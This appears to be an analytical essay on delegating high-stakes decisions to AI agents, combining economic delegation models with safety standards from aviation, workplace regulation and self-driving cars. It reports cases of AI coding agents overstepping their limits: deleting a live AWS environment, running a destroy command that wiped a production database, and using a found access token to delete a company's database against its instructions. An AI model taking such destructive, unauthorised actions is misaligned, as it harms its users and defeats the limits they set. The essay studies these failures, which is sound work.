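# Delegating High-Stakes Decisions to Automated Systems

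## What is handed over when a system decides?

Delegation means giving a person or a system the authority to make a decision without asking first. The principal gives the authority and the delegate receives it. Patients delegate to surgeons and legislatures to agencies, and people have long delegated to machines, from autopilots to trading programs. In the past two years the delegate has often been an AI agent, a program built on a large language model that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a command line or an email account. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of interactions where users handed its coding agent a whole task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. A principal who delegates no longer has to attend to every choice, but gets some results that nobody approved,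 including some that the principal would have refused.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, let an AI coding tool named Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that the tool chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon rejects that account and blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of access permissions. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and that no customers asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has an interest in that version, and Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that an internal document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor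 in a wider run of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents.

The two accounts differ over blame but contain the same elements. The engineers delegated a change to Kiro and gave it discretion, the range of choices a delegate may make on its own. On the Financial Times's account, that range included deleting the environment. Delegating a task always involves some discretion. As Mittal and colleagues point out, an instruction like "fix a piece of code" leaves open how to do it, so the agent has to decide. Kiro also had operating limits, the boundaries that a principal sets in advance on what a system may do alone. These were the authorisation prompt and the permissions of the role, and at least the permissions were wider than anyone intended.

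It is less clear whether the stakes were high. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a delegated task, and two of them mostly determine whether the stakes are high. Criticality is the severity of the consequences if the task goes badly. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects, which is possible after drafting an email but not after sending it. Losing a cost-tracking page for a day was not severe, and Amazon was able to rebuild the service. The same kind of action against a hospital's records would be both severe and hard to undo.

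### Approving an action, a plan or a policy

A person can approve a single action, a plan of many actions, or a policy that covers a class of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers all three, according to its documentation. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it reads, explores and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the source files until the user accepts the plan. A user can also write "allow" rules, which pre-approve every command of a certain form, or work in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Interactive sessions now usually start in auto mode.

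Each of these steps takes the person further from what actually happens. A plan describes future actions incompletely, and the agent may also depart from it. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from the discussion site Reddit and found 6,623 instances in which users described an agent mishandling a task they had entrusted to it. Departures from the expected course of work, often from a plan the user had accepted, made up 11.5% of them. (That is a share of complaints. It does not tell how often agents abandon plans, and the study's own survey of 73 experienced users found no correlation between how often people post about a failure and how often they meet it.)

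Approval is even further removed from individual decisions when a person approves a policy. Suppose a retailer lets a system issue refunds of up to $50 without asking, and it issues 40,000 in a year. The manager approved the rule but not each refund, because the facts that would make a particular refund sensible or foolish did not yet exist when she signed it. For purposes of blame, approving the rule does count to some extent as approving the refunds made under it, since she chose the rule and can be asked to defend it. But she can defend the rule and still consistently say that she would have turned down a particular refund had she seen it.

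A person can agree to even a single action without foreseeing its outcome. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how this happened to him in February 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. He had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to find the duplicates so he could remove them. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", on the grounds that Terraform could most cleanly remove what it had created. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he did not stop the agent.

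Grigorev had not noticed that the agent had meanwhile unpacked an older state file from an archive he had pointed it to, and that this file listed the live platform behind his online courses. The command deleted the database, the servers, the network and the automatic backups. Two and a half years of student work were lost until Amazon's support staff found a hidden snapshot and restored it 24 hours later. He had seen the command before it ran and thought it would delete the duplicates, but the older file, which he had not looked at, changed what it deleted. People approve an action as they understand it, so their approval doesn't cover outcomes outside that understanding. Anthropic's designers seem to have had this problem in mind. In auto mode, a user who types "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a code project) has not authorized the command, because the message must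 also name the branch it would overwrite.

### Three kinds of unapproved outcome

An unapproved outcome is a result that no human agreed to before it happened, even if they would have agreed. This definition covers very different cases, and some notation helps to separate them. Let C be everything the system can do, P the part of C that the principal has authorised, and A the part of C that the principal would accept after inspecting each result.

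The outcomes in both P and A are welcome. Good outcomes are the reason to delegate, and in a good arrangement they are nearly all that matters, but people do not always feel easy about them. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally et al., 2026) describes "delegation regret" among students using a general-purpose AI agent. Participants rated the agent's work as successful, averaging 4.30 or more on four of five tasks, but still regretted that it had acted without authorisation. The regret was strongest when the task was an email. Even participants who had explicitly asked for the action expected the agent to request approval again at the last step. So a person may want a say in the decision as well as a good outcome, and the outcome does not make up for not having one.

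Outcomes in P but outside A are authorised and unwelcome, meaning that the system stayed within its authority but the principal would have refused them. One Reddit user in the study by Mittal and colleagues watched an agent call a language model separately for each of 50 items, which nobody had forbidden, when a simple lookup would have done. Grigorev's loss arguably belongs here too, since by his own account he had treated running Terraform's destroy command as something he could delegate. But one could also say that he had authorised only the deletion of duplicates. The answer depends on whether his permissions or his intentions set the boundary of P, and he had never written that boundary down.

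Outcomes in C but outside P are unauthorised, even if the principal might have liked them. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from the cloud provider Railway, that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion request. The token was valid for everything in the customer's account, so Railway's servers carried out the request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*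 puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

The PocketOS agent had no authority to delete the database, but it was able to because the limit was written down with no mechanism to enforce it. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, treats this distinction between capability and authority as central. Capability is what a system can technically do, and authority is the right to do it, which a principal must grant. Professional norms and the fear of consequences keep people from exceeding their authority. An employee with a key to the stockroom, for example, knows that the key is not permission to empty it. Only access controls and checks reliably keep software within its authority. Without them, according to Bucci and Lu, systems act up to the limit of what they can do.

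Only authorised outcomes, whether welcome or unwelcome, follow from delegation itself. Granting discretion over P lets the delegate pick any member of P. The principal could guarantee that P contains nothing unwelcome only by examining its members one by one, which is the work delegation was supposed to save. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes an ideal in which the human has a reasonable guarantee that the system merely implements the human's will. In that ideal, P lies wholly inside A. According to the paper, this is rare in practice, partly because the people who use a system often do not understand it well enough to know what they have accepted. A principal can still shrink P, but this removes welcome outcomes along with unwelcome ones, and economists have models of when the trade-off is worthwhile.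 Unauthorised outcomes, by contrast, result from a failure of limits, so a principal who enforced P perfectly would eliminate them without giving up any discretion they had meant to grant.

Amazon described the December outage as a failure of limits, "not an AI autonomy issue". Employees who spoke to the Financial Times said engineers had let an agent handle a problem by itself and got a solution they would not have chosen. Both accounts can be true, and the public record does not show how much each problem contributed. The remedies differ, however. Correcting the role's permissions would fix the problem Amazon described, but if the employees are right, a correctly configured agent could still do something similar within its permissions. The mandatory peer review that Amazon added for access to live systems partly addresses both problems.

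### Where the person stands, and why lists run out

A second set of terms describes the person's position while the system works. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect, as in Claude Code's Manual mode. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene in time. Claude Code also has settings for this, meant for automated pipelines, in which the program blocks anything outside its pre-approved list and never waits for an answer. These positions are easy to confuse with the levels of approval, but the two vary separately. Someone who has approved only a broad policy may still watch every action taken under it, or may watch none of them.

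A principal may not need to approve each action of a simple system, because they can list in advance everything it might do. For the purposes of delegation, a system is complex when no one can write that list. Older automated assistants mostly worked within fixed sets of actions. An agent built on a language model interprets a loosely worded request and, as Bucci and Lu note, determines its approach only once it is running, so it may be impossible to foresee even which permissions it will need. Opacity is a separate issue from complexity. Loi and Spielkamp doubt that "black box" models, whose workings even their programmers cannot put into rules, are the only source of trouble, since a clerk can misuse a scoring program that is fully readable.

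The documentation for auto mode shows how complexity affects operating limits. By default, the reviewing model blocks about forty kinds of action, including "terraform destroy". Some entries are broad, such as deploying to live systems. Others, such as deleting files from a shared scratch folder by pattern rather than by name, are so specific that they seem to have been added after incidents. Later versions of the program added more. No such list can be complete, so the reviewing model is also delegated the job of judging whether an unforeseen action resembles the listed ones. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

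### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

A principal who can neither list what the delegate will do nor inspect all of it afterwards has to trust the delegate. The philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" distinguishes trust from reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform. Kant's neighbours relied on his punctual walks to tell the time, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in. To trust someone, for Baier, is to put something one cares about in their power and let them decide how to look after it, expecting that they will not use the opportunity to do harm. That discretion has limits. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However kind the motive, the babysitter has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents handed over only the care of their child. In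 the terms used above, the purple nursery is an unauthorised outcome, whether or not the parents like it.

Trust is the principal's attitude toward the delegate, while trustworthiness is whatever in the delegate justifies that attitude, and one can exist without the other. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching trust to trustworthiness. Experience alone may not be enough to do this. The experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated the most severe failures as also the hardest to notice, so a long run without visible trouble is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems.

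Mark Ryan, in his 2020 paper "In AI We Trust", argues that machines cannot be trusted at all. On his analysis, the fuller kinds of trust require a trusted party that can be moved by goodwill or held responsible for a breach, and an AI system can be neither. We can only predict that it will perform, which is reliance. Ryan also warns that talk of "trustworthy AI" lets the people who build and deploy these systems shift their responsibility onto something that cannot bear it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason to take him seriously. A scientist who operates a facility knows that what they do now can affect their own future, and this makes the delegation more stable before anything has gone wrong. When an AI system errs, the response happens outside the system and plays no such part in the process that selected the action.

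Ryan is probably right that a coding agent can't betray anyone, but "mere reliance" is also a poor description of Grigorev's situation. He left his agent a good deal to decide and was vulnerable to how it made those decisions, whereas Kant's neighbours left Kant nothing to decide for them. Baier's point about discretion therefore applies to machines, even if her point about goodwill does not. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen would go further, because he treats trust as an unquestioning attitude that a climber can take towards a rope.

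A less contentious reply accepts Ryan's point about machines but looks at the arrangement in which they are used. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that we need to assess the relation of delegation between the system and the people it acts for, as well as the system's properties. This arrangement includes people, who can bear responsibility, so calling it trustworthy does not relieve them of that responsibility.

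A working definition of trustworthy delegation then has four parts: a stated tolerance, meaning the rate and severity of bad outcomes that the principal or a regulator accepts in advance; evidence that the system stays within that tolerance; means to stop and correct the system; and someone who answers for the results. None of this requires the machine to have a conscience. Grigorev's arrangement had the last part, since he wrote that the incident was his fault. It had no stated tolerance, and instead of evidence he relied on backups that he had never fully tried to restore. He was able to stop the command but didn't know the one fact that would have led him to do so.

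Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation are authorisation, bounded scope, oversight that users can understand, the ability to contest what the system does, and the preservation of people's practical capacities. Unlike the working definition, they require neither a number nor a proof. The last condition matches none of the four parts, but it matters for the power to stop and correct the system, because people who stopped doing the work themselves long ago may not recognise when to use that power.

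## Why would anyone accept outcomes they did not approve?

People delegate mainly because the delegate knows something they don't, and learning it themselves would be more trouble than living with some unwelcome choices. Economists have modelled this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly with managers, agencies and juries in mind. Bengt Holmström set out the basic model in his 1978 thesis and in "On the Theory of Delegation" (1984). In his model, only the delegate can see the facts of the case, but the delegate wants something slightly different from the person delegating, called the principal. The principal cannot use pay to correct for this difference, and can only choose a set of permitted actions and let the delegate pick from it. Holmström worked out when the best set is a single unbroken range. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list on the subject,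 he also showed that the delegate should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop orders stock each week, measured on a scale where 1 is the most it could ever sell. The right order equals that week's demand, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the delegate sees demand before the order goes out. The delegate dislikes empty shelves and always wants to order 0.2 more than the principal would. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the order and demand, so missing by 0.2 means a loss of 0.04 and missing by 0.5 means a loss of 0.25. Apart from the shop, these are Holmström's assumptions as restated in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009).

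If the principal decides alone, her best order is 0.5. Her weekly loss is then (0.5 − x)², which averages 1/12, or about 0.083, as x runs from 0 to 1. If she lets the delegate choose every order, each one is 0.2 too high and she loses 0.04 every week, which is less than half as much, even though she never gets the order she wanted.

The principal does better still with a cap of 0.8. When demand is below 0.6, the delegate over-orders by 0.2 as before. These weeks make up 60% of the total and contribute 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the average loss. When demand is above 0.6, the delegate would order more than 0.8, but the cap limits the order to 0.8. Demand in those weeks averages 0.8, so the principal would have ordered the same amount if she had known only that demand was above 0.6. Those weeks add another 0.005, for an average loss of about 0.029.

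For any gap b up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − b, and the average loss is b² − 4b³/3. At a gap of 0.5, the loss is back to 1/12, so the principal gains nothing by delegating. Anesi and Seidmann cite a 1991 proof by Melumad and Shibano that no other mechanism is better for her than the best permitted set.

She could also keep the decision and ask the delegate what demand is, but she knows the delegate has a reason to exaggerate. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the standard one for such talk, a delegate with these preferences can credibly tell her only whether demand is below or above 0.1. If she acted on finer reports, the delegate would gain by overstating demand. She orders 0.05 if told that demand is below 0.1 and 0.55 if told that it is above. When demand is exactly 0.1, the delegate would like an order of 0.3, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport when demand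 is lower or higher than that. Her average loss is 0.061.

| Arrangement | Average loss | Largest possible miss |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides alone | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| Principal asks for advice, then decides | 0.061 | 0.45 |
| Delegate decides without limits | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| Delegate decides, capped at 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.20 |

Under the cap, the delegate orders what the principal would have chosen with the same information only when demand is exactly 0.8. In 35% of weeks, when demand is between 0.3 and 0.65, she would have done better by ignoring the delegate and ordering 0.5. She still gains about 0.054 on average by delegating, because the delegate's order is never off by more than 0.2, while her order of 0.5 can be off by 0.5. An auditor who reviewed the orders one at a time could find fault with practically all of them, and it would still be right to delegate. Comparing the arrangement's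 average loss with that of the alternatives is therefore a better test than asking whether she would have approved each outcome.

Delegation can be better than advice in other cases too. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because a delegate who expects a veto has reason to distort its proposals, and some of the information that made delegation worthwhile is then lost.

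### Authority on paper

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate consider several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The superior has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Some projects are bad enough that neither would pick one blindly. If the superior learns what they are worth, she chooses her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match.

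An uninformed superior approves whatever her subordinate proposes. This is rational because his proposals benefit her on average, while a project she picked blindly might be a disaster. If she knows the facts in one case out of ten and he knows them in nine out of ten, she formally approves every project that goes ahead but makes the choice herself in only 10% of cases. He effectively makes it in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and nothing happens in the remaining 9%.

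In the model, if both sides put in the same effort either way, a superior who keeps the right to approve gains E × e × (1 − α) × B over one who gives it up. The right to overrule makes a difference only when both sides know the facts and want different things, so it is worth nothing to an approver who never knows the facts. With the figures above and α at 0.8, the right is worth less than 2% of B.

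Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that move real authority downwards even when the organisation chart stays the same. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and she checks urgent decisions only briefly. If her interests and theirs match well enough, she approves without checking at all. Large numbers of subordinates and urgent decisions are both common where people supervise AI agents, and Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that an AI system can also steer decisions that managers still formally make, by selecting which options they see and how to frame the trade-offs.

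Grigorev's approval of "terraform destroy" fits this description. He had formal authority over the command, but its safety depended on a file he had not looked at. Aghion and Tirole mention that if a subordinate can produce evidence that an uninformed approver can easily check, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful options. Grigorev might have insisted on a list of everything the command would delete and checked it for the live database, without needing to understand the rest of the agent's work.

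### When a disaster is possible

Missing an order by 0.2 is a mild failure. Suppose the delegate also has a small probability q, each time it acts, of doing something disastrous that the principal would never do herself, such as wiping the shop's records, with a loss of L. Her average loss is then 0.029 + qL with capped delegation and 0.083 if she decides alone, so delegating is better only if qL is below about 0.054. If L is 1,000, which is 4,000 times the worst loss she could suffer by ordering 0.5, then q has to be below about 1 in 18,500.

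A better-matched delegate hardly raises the probability of disaster that the principal can tolerate. Even if the delegate wanted exactly what she wants, she would gain at most 0.083 by delegating, and the tolerable probability would rise only to 1 in 12,000. Reducing L, the loss from the disaster, helps much more. If a tested backup or a narrower access token cuts L from 1,000 to 10, she can accept a probability of about 1 in 185. So in high-stakes cases, limits on what a delegate can destroy matter more than small differences in its preferences.

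The condition needs two qualifications. First, people also wipe records. If the principal would cause the same disaster with probability r, only the difference between q and r counts against delegation, and if the delegate is more careful than she is, the disaster term favors delegation. Second, the condition compares averages. At exactly the break-even rate, a system that made 1,000 decisions a year would have about a 5% chance of causing at least one disaster that year, and about a 63% chance over 18,500 decisions. A large insurer might accept that, but a firm that could not survive one disaster would need a much lower q than the formula gives.

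### Where AI systems depart from the models

In Holmström's model, the principal knows exactly how far the delegate's preferences differ from hers. Nobody knows this about an AI system, and the uncertainty itself adds to the expected loss. Suppose the gap in the shop example is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, so that it still averages 0.2. Because the loss is squared, the average loss from delegation without limits rises from 0.04 to 0.08, which is hardly better than deciding alone. With the best cap, which tightens from 0.8 to about 0.72, the average loss is only 0.044. An unknown gap is therefore a reason to give the delegate less discretion, but only sometimes a reason to give it none. It also strengthens the case for asking the delegate for advice instead. *Accept or Reject*, in a footnote on a related model, credits Marco Ottaviani with showing in 2000 that asking beats delegating when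 the delegate's bias is uncertain. That should hold at least against delegation without limits, since a principal who only asks for advice can always ignore it.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes even less knowledge. The principal doesn't know how likely the different circumstances are, so she chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. The best rule has a default action that is always available, a forbidden range just above it, and sometimes a further range of permitted actions whose limits she sets at random. With a gap of 0.5, the default is about 0.41 and the delegate may not choose anything between 0.41 and 0.59. The forbidden range prevents the delegate from going slightly above the default in every case, so the delegate leaves the default only when the facts justify a big step. This rule reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.17, compared with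 0.25 under the best fixed set of permissions.

For AI systems, the more useful result from He and colleagues is that a rule designed for the largest possible gap also protects against every smaller one, even if the gap varies with the circumstances, so a principal needs to know only an upper bound. But they also assume that the delegate always errs in the same known direction, towards more. This is plausible for an agent that tends to overspend, but much less so for one told to fix a piece of code, which can go wrong in ways that do not lie on any single scale.

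The gap may also change, for instance when a developer updates the model. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting a system's authority as evidence about it comes in. That seems sensible for stock orders, but Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, caution that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. Under the disaster condition, the principal would have to learn about an event that she cannot let happen even once.

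Pay and punishment matter less than one might expect. Holmström's model has no payments, and in Aghion and Tirole's basic version the subordinate gets a fixed wage and does not respond to money. But some of their conclusions rest on human motives. One of the main reasons they give for giving up formal authority is that a subordinate investigates harder when nobody can overrule him. The possibility of rejection presumably doesn't make a program try less hard, so this reason mostly disappears, leaving the approver's time and the delay as the drawbacks of requiring approval. Whether Dessein's result about vetoes still holds is less clear, because a system that developers had trained to win approval could learn to slant its proposals much as a person would.

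Aghion and Tirole also assume that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, because a bad project would hurt him too. This assumption makes it reasonable to approve a proposal without understanding it. An AI agent has no such stake and may propose a drastic step because it has the facts wrong. If its proposals in some class of cases do more harm than good on average, an approver who cannot check them should refuse by default. Aghion and Tirole set aside full delegation where the subordinate could impose "very bad decisions".

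A principal can also let the delegate act first and intervene afterwards, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. She overrules the delegate only when the harm she would prevent outweighs the drawbacks of reversing course. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assert that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority never leaves the top. That may be true of a sales plan, but not of an action nobody can reverse, where a principal who steps in afterwards has in effect delegated fully.

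Conversation is another safeguard in human organisations, and the formal models mostly leave it out. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and correct a misreading, drawing on years of shared training and custom. An AI agent's principal has to spell out those background reasons in advance, in a form the agent can track and she can later inspect. In the shop example, she would write down why the cap exists as well as what it is.

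A delegate that sees more can serve the principal worse, because it can also pursue its own preferences more precisely. Anesi and Seidmann found that when the gap between the delegate's and the principal's preferences is intermediate, some "amateur" who cannot tell certain situations apart serves the principal better than a full expert with the same gap. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which Alice can choose whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She earns 2 on average if she always opens it. Bob gets a clue about the contents, and if he wanted what she wants, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But his own payoff is hers plus 4 or hers minus 3, at random, so his choices earn her only about 1.92 on average across the twelve possible cases. She loses slightly more from his different preferences than she gains from his information, so she should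 decide for herself.

Herrmann and colleagues' general conclusion does not require the principal to know the gap. She would need near-perfect alignment between her values and the system's, and trust in its beliefs, to delegate every possible decision to it. To delegate a particular class of decisions, she only needs to expect the system to do better than she would on the problems likely to come up. They also consider reach, their term for the options open to the delegate but not to the principal. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob share the same beliefs and values, but Bob can open two good boxes that Alice cannot, which raises the average payoff per problem from 0.67 to 1.9. She could pay him a fee of up to about 1.2 per problem and still come out ahead. Reach can also include much worse options, as it did for the PocketOS agent after it found the access token.

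## How many bad outcomes are tolerable?

The break-even rate works in the shop example because the owner bears every loss herself and can put a price on it. When a failure can kill someone, or harms people who had no part in the decision to delegate, somebody has to choose a tolerable failure rate instead. Aviation regulators, industrial-safety inspectors and software engineers all had to do this before AI agents existed, and they chose quite different methods.

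### One in a billion

The best-known figure comes from aircraft certification. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises manufacturers on how to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. Failures with worse effects must be less likely.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
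|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure came from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one per ten million flight hours for all system failures combined. Checking every hazard against that combined limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours.

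The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose a fleet flies 90 million hours over its life. One kind of failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening in that time, but a hundred such kinds would together cause about nine disasters. Most kinds are presumably well below the limit. The FAA states that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because airlines' safety in service has remained acceptable.

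The number is also only one of aviation's safety requirements. A manufacturer normally may not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however small the calculated probability, and it can't rely on the calculation if experience indicates that the failure does happen. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on pilots' errors, so manufacturers have to show by other means that a crew will notice a failure and cope with it. An AI agent's bad decision is more like a pilot's error than a worn pump, so aviation's number is harder to apply to AI than it looks.

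### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks, also sets limits but requires more than staying within them. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if those responsible have made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

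Under ALARP, a firm has to take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. A precaution that would prevent one death every ten years was therefore worth about £100,000 a year. A firm could not refuse it for costing £120,000 a year, but probably could if it cost several million a year.

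This duty usually matters more than the upper limits, which HSE admits "rarely bite". The death rate among British construction workers in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit. HSE keeps the limits anyway because cost-benefit analysis alone doesn't cap the risk to any one person. HSE also rejects simply requiring the best available technology, which would force furniture factories to be as clean as those that produce medicines.

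### Spending an error budget

Software engineers sometimes decide that a certain amount of failure is worth accepting. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in its book on running reliable services, describes how a product manager sets a target, such as answering 99.999% of queries successfully each quarter. The 0.001% of queries that may fail is the error budget. A fault that makes 0.0002% of queries fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers can release new versions while some budget remains. Once it runs out, releases stop while engineers make the service more reliable.

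Google tries not to exceed a service's reliability target by much, because extra reliability takes money and time from other improvements. In its example, a service with revenue of $1 million would gain only $900 by raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99%, and an incremental improvement may cost 100 times as much as the previous one.

A principal could run an agent in the same way and withdraw its authority to act alone once it had used up the quarter's budget. Exceeding the limit would then have a set consequence, which neither a one-in-a-billion limit nor ALARP provides by itself. Someone must have the power to withdraw that authority, and the method suits only harms small enough to tolerate individually and count toward a total. If a fault showed one user's private contacts to another, for example, Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers fixed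 it.

### Which human driver?

Governments have mostly decided how much harm from self-driving cars is tolerable by comparing them with human drivers. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the British government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them. Self-driving cars could meet only one of these aims. For example, if they matched careful drivers but drew many passengers away from trains, total deaths might rise.

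A careful and competent driver is safer than an average one, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In June 2026 the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* proposed holding automated vehicles to a standard "equivalent to" that of a careful and competent driver, not a higher one. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard and that a draft UN regulation used the same test. It also expected a stricter rule to delay the safety benefits.

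Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined because the first British deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after a car is on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The principles are easier to apply before authorisation, but they don't specify how many deaths would be too many.

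*Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of an ethics commission appointed by Germany's federal transport ministry, concludes that the state should not license automated driving unless it promises less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Once a system meets that condition, the commission does not regard technically unavoidable accidents as a reason to keep it off the road. But the commission also wants the technology to prevent accidents wherever practically possible, so manufacturers should keep improving a system even after it is safer than human drivers.

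### No worse, much better, or as good as practicable

The argument for accepting a system that is no worse than a person, or only slightly better, is that people will die while we wait for a safer one. Suppose human driving kills 1,000 people a year, a system that is 10% safer could replace all of it today, and one that is 80% safer will be ready in five years whether or not the first is used. Waiting for the better system would mean 500 extra deaths. Some operators may not face this dilemma, because their systems may already be much safer than human drivers. The Department for Transport cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States. The department cautions that this may not hold for other companies or on British roads.

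Requiring a system to be much better than a person gives a margin for error. If a system is estimated to be 10% safer than people, but that figure could be off by 30 percentage points in either direction, the system may well be more dangerous than the people it replaces. A margin also helps if failures come in clusters or if the public gives up on the technology after a few bad crashes. But requiring one delays adoption, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much better is enough.

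Requiring risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) can demand improvements that neither comparison with humans would. Suppose a system makes a tenth as many errors as people do, and a cheap extra check would halve the errors that remain. The system is already much better than a person, but ALARP would require the operator to add the check. The rule also applies to tasks that no person could do, such as screening every card payment in milliseconds. On its own, though, it sets no minimum level of safety, since even the best practicable version of a badly conceived system can still be very dangerous.

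These standards work better together, and the German commission's rules already combine two of them. Exceeding human performance is a sensible condition for starting to delegate, and reducing bad outcomes as far as practicable is a sensible duty from then on. The required margin above human performance should probably depend on how uncertain the estimates are and how much damage a single fault could do.

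### A hundred errors on one day

Suppose a group of hospitals makes ten million medication decisions a year. People order a dangerous overdose once in 10,000 decisions, or 1,000 times a year. An automated system does so once in 100,000 decisions, or 100 times a year. By any of the human baselines above, the hospitals should use the system.

That conclusion depends on when the errors happen. If people err independently, there are about three overdoses on a normal day and about nine on the worst day of a typical year. If the system's errors were also independent, a day with five or more overdoses would happen less than once in 250 years. But every hospital runs the same software, and a single faulty update could cause all 100 overdoses on the same day.

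Suppose staff can treat ten overdoses a day, and each treated overdose counts as one unit of harm. People's errors then cause about 1,000 units of harm a year, because staff can treat practically all of them. The system's 100 errors all happen on one day, so staff can treat only ten, and the total harm is 10 units plus 90 times the harm of an untreated overdose. If an untreated overdose is more than 11 times as harmful as a treated one, the system causes more harm than people do, with a tenth of the errors. An untreated overdose seems quite likely to be that much worse, because most treated patients would recover and many untreated patients might not.

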